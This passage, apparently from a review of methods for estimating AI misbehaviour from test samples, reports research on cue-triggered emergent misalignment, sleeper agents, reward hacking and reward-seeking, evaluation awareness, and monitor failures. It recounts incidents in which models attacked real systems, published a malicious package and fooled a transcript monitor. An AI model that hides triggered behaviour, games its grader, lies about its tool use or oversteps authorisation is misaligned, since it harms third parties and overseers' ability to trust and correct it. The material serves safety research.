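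These findings are compatible because a change in training can push many behaviours in the same direction even though finished models differ for many other reasons. A company that wants to certify a finished model has to rely on the correlation across finished models, and at 0.107 it could infer very little about cheating from a good honesty score. Some pairs of evaluations were much more closely related, such as the new conversations and DeceptionBench, a test of deception, whose scores had a correlation of 0.84.

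The training experiment is closer to ordinary practice than fine-tuning on purely harmful data is, because 95% of the training was standard. Its evidence that good behaviour resists later damage is weaker. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model with trait training kept more of its good behaviour outside health than a comparison model did. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the traits may not have caused the difference.

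### Misbehaviour that appears only with a cue

Harmful examples in real training data are usually mixed with many harmless ones. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, including one about how to make a quick buck. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when it was told "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip".

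They also mixed insecure code with helpful conversations. As a cue, they used a system prompt that asked for the answer in the form of a Python string, a piece of text inside a program. Both models looked much safer without it:

| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers to standard questions | Misaligned answers with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
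| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The coding prompt is a trigger in Srivastava's sense. It never appears in the standard questions, so t = 0. For GPT-4o with 20% insecure code, the extra loss L is about 0.22. If one in ten real conversations contained this trigger, the failure rate would rise by about 2.2 percentage points. Asking more standard questions wouldn't reveal this increase, but 12 answers under the coding prompt would have a 95% chance of including a misaligned one.

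Later training on good examples removed most, but not all, of the misaligned behaviour. A GPT-4o model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt, about ten times its rate without the prompt. At a rate of 0.41%, even a tester who knew to use the prompt would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned one.

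One of the original control datasets also caused misalignment that depended on a cue in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on this dataset, in which users request insecure code for legitimate purposes. The model answered the standard questions well, but when the prompt described preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the rate was 0.3%. A tester who had used only the standard questions, or only GPT-4o, would have concluded that the dataset was harmless.

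### Safety training on chat and misbehaviour in agents

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task as intended. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat in a realistic reinforcement learning pipeline at Anthropic also became misaligned in other ways. The researchers then gave these models safety training on chat-like prompts, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people would rate highly.

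Dubiński and colleagues report that the safety training reduced misalignment to zero on evaluations that resembled chat, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some agentic evaluations. For instance, if a model had misbehaved in 10% of agentic tasks before the training and 70% of that misalignment remained, it would still misbehave in 7% of them.

This is a reason for the company with 1,000 clean conversations to test its assistant again before giving it access to email or a customer database. The safety training and the chat evaluations shared a format, so good chat results were poor evidence about agentic tasks. A test set that covers many subjects in only one format could have the same gap.

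This study comes closer to ordinary training than the insecure-code experiments because the models learned to cheat for high scores through reinforcement learning. But the researchers had first told them about ways to cheat, through artificial documents or prompts, so the study can't show how often models would discover these unaided. Some widely used models also cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by the evaluation group METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The test does not show that the cheating had spread into other kinds of misconduct.

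MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%. During training, this technique adds an instruction that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable or expected, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general tendency. Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether the instruction could become a cue for the bad behaviour.

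Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. When a test prompt included that instruction, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then inoculated ten more models by training them with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Seven of them gave that name in at most 1% of replies when the test had no system prompt. But the nine models in which inoculation had worked gave it nearly 100% of the time when the test used the training system prompt. Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also often brought the name back.

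The rates from the Hitler experiment are not estimates for Claude, because these experiments used ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and conditions closer to Anthropic's reduced the problem. In a milder experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers and the original inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after learning from another model's replies, but 11.6% after learning from its own. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 to 3.1%.

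### Planted triggers

In earlier experiments, researchers planted triggers on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave maliciously when a trigger was present. Under some conditions, the behaviour survived the standard safety training methods of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against them. Because the researchers had planted the hidden behaviour themselves, the experiment couldn't show how often ordinary training would create one.

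Later work has partly filled this gap. In the fish experiment, training produced a trigger even though nobody told the model to behave differently at sea. The trigger still required poisonous recipes in the training data, and how common comparable data is in commercial models' training remains unknown. The cues were also easy to find because the researchers knew what the data contained.

### Contrasting beliefs about the grader

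A model can score well because it does what its developers intend, or because it does what it believes its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, will reward. Højmark and colleagues call the second tendency reward-seeking. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, both tendencies lead to the same outputs, so ordinary test results can't show which one a model has.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separate the explanations by changing what the model believes. They write thousands of artificial documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, describing a world where the grader and the users have different preferences. For example, the grader may prefer list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while the users prefer explicit loops. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents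 with the preferences reversed, then give both copies the same programming tasks.

Let R₁ be the share of programs with list comprehensions from the copy that believes the grader prefers them and the users don't. Let R₂ be the share from the other copy. The researchers calculate

gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the model's behaviour matches the grader's preference. Measuring the gap in log-odds keeps it from shrinking merely because a model already uses comprehensions almost always or almost never.

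The documents describe only what people and graders want, never how AI models respond, so the model can't get a positive gap by imitating other models. They also need to include two parties with opposite preferences. In earlier trials with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required list comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with the law and started using comprehensions. A test that mentioned only EU law would have made the model seem to care about EU law.

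Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a model might recognise the test. In one example the researchers selected, GPT-5.5 noticed that the prompt contrasted the grader's preferences with the users', treated this as a test, and wrote the code that users preferred.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified each version's target. Planting the preferences made for a good test because the researchers knew the right answers in advance. The result shows that the method can recognise strong preferences trained into a model, but it may be less reliable for weak or inconsistent ones that arise on their own.

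They then applied it to saved versions of o3 from a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership preferred honesty. When the documents reversed these preferences, the rate was 9%. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. Reversing the beliefs therefore changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 68 in the late version and 2.1 in the early one.

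The model's dependence on the grader seems to have grown during training. In 14 sets of coding tests, the late versions also sided more with the grader on harmless questions of style, while their behaviour in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. Training gpt-oss-120b specifically on reward hacking had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

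Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, since a model might follow its grader in programming but not in conversation. The versions of o3 they tested were also not the released product. The fine-tuning may have changed more than beliefs about preferences. On the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent.

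The method doesn't show why a model tries to please its grader. A model that values high scores for their own sake could produce the same gap as a schemer trying to avoid correction. The method therefore narrows down the explanations for good behaviour but doesn't establish that a model has a good disposition. For the late version of o3, it does give strong evidence that the model's honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted. Ordinary honesty tests with a good grader could not have shown this, however many were run.

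### Why a trait spreads during reinforcement learning

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a theory of why reinforcement learning makes some traits more common. Its mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the training pressures that change how often a model shows a trait. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework in experiments on several training pipelines. They hope such measurements will help researchers test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

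*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A simplified calculation shows why variety could matter. Suppose that in each environment the model can use either a habit that works only there or a general strategy that works everywhere, such as reward-seeking. Each local habit starts out 1,000 times as likely as the general strategy. Training consists of 1,000 steps divided equally among the environments, and each step multiplies the weight of every strategy that works in the current environment by 1.01. With one environment, both weights grow equally, so the habit remains 1,000 times as likely. With ten environments, the weight of each local habit grows by a factor of 1.01^100, or about 2.7, while the weight of the general strategy grows by a factor of 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. The general strategy ends up nearly eight times as likely as each local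 habit.

Real training reinforces a strategy only when the model tries it, so a very rare strategy might never get started. *Physics of RL* studies the effect of starting probability in its own toy model, where enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even when its starting probability is low. The boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold reduction in starting probability multiplies the required variety by about the same factor.

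Like reward-seeking, doing what the developers intend is a general strategy, so variety in the training environments doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over good behaviour. Both score equally well where the grader rewards what the developers want, but reward-seeking scores higher where the grader makes exploitable mistakes. Adding environments to cover more of real use may therefore eliminate many narrow bad habits without eliminating reward-seeking. A toy model can show the direction of this pressure, but finding its size requires measurements on real training runs, such as those on o3.

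### Whether models behave differently in tests

A reward-seeking model has an incentive to behave differently when it is being graded. The models in EvalDetectBench could usually distinguish tests from real use when asked, but this matters to the company only if they also behave differently. Li and colleagues point out that such a difference could make test results either better or worse than behaviour in real use. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it treats its actions in a simulation as having no consequences.

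Experiments differ widely in how much they find that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. In the work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, removing this awareness increased misbehaviour. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which inserting or removing remarks about being tested, in the written reasoning of models with public weights, had at most small effects on their answers. Both results could be right, since being watched is more relevant to breaking a rule than to answering a question.

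In other 2026 work cited there, Aranguri and Bloom found that models often behave more safely when they mention being tested. This correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the reasoning, because an obviously dangerous prompt may both look like a test and make a model more careful. Deckenbach and colleagues found that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely even when they never mention being tested. If so, a company that discards conversations in which the model mentions being tested would still have some biased results.

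*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses a model with a planted marker to study awareness of being tested that the model doesn't mention. Awareness varies from prompt to prompt, and the marker labels each case. The paper also describes 2026 work by another group, which used type hints (notes in a program about the kind of data it handles) as the sign of awareness and looked for replies in which the model added them without mentioning a test. Researchers can use such labels to check whether a detection method finds the unmentioned cases. A planted marker cannot show how often an ordinary model reacts to tests. A method that detects the marker could also miss a reaction produced by ordinary training, which may have no visible sign and a different internal cause.

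## Forecasts and records from larger samples and real use

A model that behaves identically in tests and in real use can still pass every test and fail after release, because users send it far more queries than testers do. The company's 1,000 clean conversations are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, which is far too high for a failure that must not happen even once in a million conversations. Developers have tried to address this by extrapolating from the most dangerous queries in a small sample, and by giving a new model conversations that real users had with an old one.

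### Forecasting the most dangerous queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by measuring its elicitation probability, r, which is the chance that a single reply to the query shows the behaviour being tested for. Replies are partly random, so a query that a model refuses 9,999 times may still get a harmful answer on the next attempt. Even if the model passes on two queries, r can be a thousand times as high for one as for the other.

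The method forecasts the highest values of r. Among 100,000 queries from real use, the most dangerous will typically be about as bad as the top 1-in-100,000 query in the whole population. A test of 1,000 queries probably won't include one that bad, but it does show how quickly the highest values climb as queries become rarer. To extend that climb, Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. They convert each r to a score,

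score = −ln(−ln r)

and assume that the tail of the scores has a standard shape called a Gumbel tail, for which

ln(share of queries with a higher score) = B − A × score

They fit A and B to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Only one query in N scores higher than the top 1-in-N query, so the score of that query is (ln N + B)/A. (The solution printed in the paper has the wrong sign in front of the intercept.)

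Suppose the company measures r for 1,000 queries. The tenth highest value, which marks the top 1 in 100, is e^−16, or about 1 in 8.9 million. The highest is e^−12, or about 1 in 163,000. The line through these two points has A = 8.0 and B = −26.8. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln r for the highest value by 0.75.

| Number of queries | −ln r for the most dangerous | Chance that it gets a bad reply |
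|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 12 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 5.06 | 1 in 160 |

If the company had asked each of its 1,000 queries once, it would have had about a 1 in 80,000 chance of seeing a failure. Adding up the fitted curve over 100,000 queries gives about a 0.7% chance of at least one failure. The rule of three would have allowed up to 300 failures in those 100,000 queries. The forecast is much more precise because it assumes that the line continues.

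Measuring a probability of 1 in 163,000 by sampling replies takes a very large number of samples. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues therefore picked one specific harmful answer for each topic and calculated its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to successive tokens. This is fast, but it leaves out every other way of wording the same harmful information.

### Forecast errors

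Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest r among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

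A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

The forecasts were more accurate when the probabilities were higher. In one experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. In another, they generated 100,000 system prompts and measured how often each led a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.06 powers of ten, although answers to such questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

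These experiments extrapolated over about three powers of ten at most. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating over six, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

The method fails when the sample contains no example of the relevant kind of failure. For example, the assistant that gives dangerous advice about combining medicines is asked about them in one test conversation in 10,000, so a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing the subject. The ten highest scores would then come from other subjects. The fitted line would give no sign of a problem, but its forecast for the top 1-in-10,000 query would be 1 in 8,100 when the true figure is close to 1.

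Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They hope that past use will often resemble future use, but acknowledge that attackers may change their queries in response to the model and that people may use a more capable model for new purposes.

### Newer estimates of rare failures

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured r for whole categories of harmful reply with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling needs. A more recent method, from Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, uses internal signals to select which partial replies to continue. Both methods need the model's weights.

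When Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B and took its most probable reply to each, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. After 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% had received at least one. Small changes in wording also mattered. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Phi-4 was about 1 in a million, but it rose to 19% under the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. A tester who measures r very precisely for one wording therefore learns little about r for the other wordings people will use.

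Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was a fairly easy test, because the random split put rewordings of the same request in both groups and the second group was only about twice as large as the first.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a black-box method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The tester scores a batch of random prompts by how severe the model's reply is, keeps the worst, generates similar prompts that are at least as bad, and repeats. If the tester keeps the worst tenth four times, the remaining prompts represent about 1 in 10,000 of the original distribution. Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate the probability of extremely long replies with as few as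 200 evaluations.

However, their prompts are token strings that a program derives from random numbers, not text that users type. They warn that the results are reference measures for comparing models and do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use. The same caution applies to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which multiplies a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries to predict how many incidents a developer will see. This prediction is correct only if the model fails as often on the 90 test prompts as on real queries.

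### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an existing product can draw test cases from real use before releasing a new model. Researchers at OpenAI wrote about such "production evaluations" in December 2025 and tested the idea at scale the following year. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader labelled the replies. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compared how often the labels appeared before and after release.

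They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They revised these forecasts after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. Four of the 20 show how much the forecasts' accuracy varied. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
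|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast. Assuming that it would do so as often as its predecessor would have given an error of only about a factor of three.

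Across three releases, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the real rates. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were better than an assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 categories, but no better overall.

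Replay was more useful for predicting large changes. When the real rate of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test for these categories, made up of prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7 of 13. A developer deciding on a release may care less about the exact rate than about whether something has become much worse.

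Williams and colleagues also separated errors caused by the test environment, an imperfect copy of the software around the model, from errors caused by changes in what users asked from one release to the next. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from real use had to come from the environment, such as tools that responded differently. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

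Replay also removed most of the signs that the model was being tested. A version of GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each of six conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. For coding agents, whose work depends on files and network services, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, a model trying to pick out the real session did no better than chance. The researchers had tuned the imitation against the same kind of detector, so a different one might do better.

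Outside testers rarely have access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that governments and independent researchers need realistic tests too. Williams and colleagues made predictions from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. With the public data, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time.

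These comparisons show that replay can predict what the grader will flag in real use, which can differ from the model's actual misbehaviour. If the grader never detects invented citations, it will miss them both before and after release, and the two rates will still match.

Large samples also cannot rule out rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of 1 million (the chance is about 10%). With about 700,000 real conversations, they could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of about 3 in 100,000. This limit is about seven times higher than the rule of three would give, because they assumed that their audit might miss anything that appeared fewer than ten times.

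### Carrying a model's score over to a product

Replay tests the model in a setting close to the finished product. Most published scores come from testing the model alone, but customers add a system prompt, tools, memory and an interface when they build a product around it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these additions affect different models in the same way.

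The Oxford researchers tested three models in four scaffolds: a plain chatbot, one that asked clarifying questions first, one that proposed a plan and waited for confirmation, and one with a prompt telling the model to help users check its answers. Two coders scored 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffold had produced each one. If the transcripts were divided evenly, there were 15 for each combination of model and scaffold. One of the scores, from 0 to 2, measured verification support, or how well a reply helps the user check it, for example by stating its assumptions and uncertainties.

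The checking prompt raised the average for Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o's average was 0.33 in every scaffold, including the one with the checking prompt. The scaffolds had only a weak effect on Llama-4-Scout, which did best as a plain chatbot.

For verification support at least, a scaffold's effect depended on the model. A company therefore could not have tested one model in all four scaffolds and the other two models in just one, then worked out the remaining combinations. That would have taken 6 tests instead of 12, but it works only if each scaffold adds or subtracts the same amount for every model. A company that measured the checking prompt's effect on Claude and then switched to GPT-4o to save money would lose all of the benefit. It could not have predicted this from the two models' scores as plain chatbots, which were almost the same (0.42 and 0.33).

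The study is small, and its most effective scaffold is an instruction to do what the coders scored, so the result may mostly reflect how well each model follows instructions. The study still supports the rule that a certificate should specify the scaffold as well as the model, just as Lamb and colleagues' certificates for judges hold only for a fixed system prompt. It does not show that harmful behaviour varies as much between products.

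### A simulation that was real

In 2026, several of Anthropic's capture-the-flag tests accidentally became real use. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the real internet.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described cases in which Claude models attacked real systems. In the incident that later worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with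 nearly the same name as its fictional target and attacked the real company instead.

Anthropic at first judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had reason to believe the prompt. It revised this view in September, after restarting the runs at chosen points with altered evidence. It found that stronger signs of a real internet barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and that only unambiguous proof made it stop. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real but assumed it had permission. It acted against the target in about 69% of unaltered replays, in 23% when a notice stated that access was not permitted, and in none when an operator forbade it.

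The models misbehaved while describing their surroundings as a simulation or an authorised exercise, much as Li and colleagues had suggested could happen in tests. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue the task. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, because none of them combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

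### Why the incidents don't give a rate

The rate of harmful runs depends heavily on which runs are counted. In July, Anthropic had found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. That search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. Seven harmful runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million.

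Neither figure is a usable failure rate, because nobody has counted the runs that belong in the denominator. Those are the runs in which the internet was reachable, the intended route to the goal had failed and the prompt set no limits on where to look. The seven events in the numerator aren't independent, since four of the runs were attempts at the same exercise and attacked the same company. The numerator also leaves out a separate incident that AISI reported. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access in that case and still took unauthorised actions.

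Even a complete record would show only one outcome of each situation. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, which looked reassuring in July. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise to measure how often models acted harmfully. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates apply to situations that an automated auditor designed to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often such situations arise in real use. In every harmful run, the model also treated the situation as fake in some way, which in these runs it was.

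The incidents are much stronger evidence against a claim that the models behave acceptably on every input, because a single case refutes that claim. Testers can also use them to decide which situation to sample next. Anthropic has since added exercises of this kind to its standard tests.

### From samples to an overall claim about risk

Developers combine evidence of this kind in risk reports, which assess the dangers of their models, and in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Such an argument usually has to go beyond what any one sample supports. A simple version multiplies three numbers:

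expected harmful replies = number of conversations × failure rate × share of failures that the safeguards miss

Suppose the company expects 10 million conversations a year, has bounded the failure rate at 3 in a million, and has a monitor that missed 10% of planted failures. It could then expect at most three harmful replies a year to get past the monitor. That figure may be too low, because the monitor may miss a far larger share of the model's own failures than of the planted ones.

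Anthropic's incidents are an example. Its August 2026 risk report described a monitor that reads transcripts after the event, mainly to catch sabotage. When Anthropic ran it on the incidents, the monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only around 1% of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5's written reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake, and with that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of its actions. The same biased reasoning had caused the failure and hidden it from the monitor, so multiplying the model's failure rate by the monitor's average miss rate would have badly understated the risk.

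Anthropic judges that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack and further safeguards are active. Its tests support the part about safeguards, since the classifiers that ship with its released models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. The claim about ordinary use rests more on reasoning about how such use differs from the incidents than on a sample of it. Anthropic's simulated coding tasks give some grounds for caution, because they had nothing to do with cybersecurity and Mythos 5 also tried to get past the boundaries of its test environment in about 60% of them.

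### Sampling after release

A developer that keeps sampling after release can find failures that its certification did not cover. Williams and colleagues rerun their measurements on real conversations, which also catches changes over time. They found that the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more within a single model's release period than between successive models, though updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. A certificate issued at release can therefore go out of date even if the weights stay the same.

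Continued sampling also changes what the company has to show before release. Suppose its staff read a random 1% of conversations soon after they happen and notice 80% of the bad replies among them. They then have a 0.8% chance of discovering any given bad reply. On average, users will receive 125 bad replies up to and including the first one the staff discover, and there is a 95% chance that the staff will discover one within the first 373. The failure rate affects how long this takes, but not these numbers. If the company can withdraw or repair the assistant at that point, it only has to show before release that a few hundred cases of a given kind of failure would be tolerable, rather than prove that such failures are extremely rare.

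Reading more conversations, or choosing them better, reduces the number further. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, uses reasoning models to look for signs of problems in users' responses. This should work well for mistakes that annoy users but poorly for mistakes they don't notice. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a product is in use and updating the forecast of how much longer it can run at low risk.

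All of this depends on finding failures quickly. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed anything either. At a million conversations a day, a seven-month delay would expose more than 200 million additional conversations to the failure. If a failure cannot be undone, such as help with a biological weapon that someone goes on to use, even one case is too many. The company therefore has to rule it out before release or rely on safeguards that act before the reply reaches the user.

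## Experiments with probes and audits of model internals

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a conversation from the model's activations. The model computes those activations anyway, so running a probe on every conversation, including the many that nobody will label, takes very little extra compute. A company can therefore use a probe to look for faults that are rare in tests but common in use, provided it knows how often the probe is wrong.

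### Counting triggers without reading conversations

The pharmacy chain whose assistant may give dangerous advice about combining medicines wants to know u, the share of conversations on its website that raise the subject. Suppose a probe flags 90% of the conversations about combining medicines (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of the others (its false-positive rate). Probe quality, J, is the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, here 0.8. J is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that flags both kinds of conversation equally often.

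Some flags are correct and some are false alarms, so

share flagged = sensitivity × u + false-positive rate × (1 − u)

Solving for u gives

u = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / J

If the probe flags 18% of the website's conversations, u is (0.18 − 0.10)/0.8, or 10%.

Dividing by J also magnifies the sampling error. To estimate u to within 5 percentage points, the company must estimate the flagged share to within 4 points, for which it needs 1,153 conversations at 95% confidence by Hoeffding's inequality. A person who sorted conversations by subject without mistakes would need only 738, but would have to read each one.

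Srivastava derives this estimate in the white-box part of his paper. Epidemiologists have long used the same formula to correct for errors in medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails when J = 0 because the share of positive results is then the same however common the disease is.

### Srivastava's white-box theorem

The company ultimately wants the assistant's failure rate on the website. According to Srivastava's main white-box theorem, a tester with a probe of quality J can estimate the average loss in use to within e, with a chance a of being wrong, from

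n ≥ 18 ln(12/a) / (J² e²)

inputs from the deployment distribution and the same number from the test distribution. The formula doesn't contain t, the trigger's rate in tests, so the probe seems to remove the obstacle that defeats black-box testers. With J = 0.8 and both e and a equal to 0.05, n is 61,658.

However, the white-box tester also gets samples from real use. A black-box tester with the same samples could label 738 replies and estimate the failure rate just as accurately without a probe.

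The proof also contains a mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations are about combining medicines and the assistant fails in all of them, while the other 900 go well. The probe flags 90 of the 100 and 90 of the 900. The average loss is then 90/180 = 0.5 among flagged conversations and 10/820 = 0.012 among the rest. Srivastava's correction estimates the average loss on medicine conversations as

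(0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.012) / 0.8 = 0.56

The true value is 1. For the other conversations, the correction gives −0.05, which is impossible for a loss. Combining the two estimates gives an overall failure rate of 1.2%, when the true rate is 10%. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the estimates converge to these values.

The formula is wrong because it omits a step in the proof, which multiplies each group's average loss by the group's size. Using total losses instead of averages fixes this. With 90 failures among flagged conversations and 10 among the rest, the formula then gives (0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 10)/0.8 = 100, the correct number of failures in conversations about medicines. But if we also correct the total for conversations not about medicines and add the two, the probe's error rates cancel, leaving 90 + 10 failures in 1,000 conversations. The repaired estimate is therefore the average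 of the labelled losses and doesn't depend on the probe.

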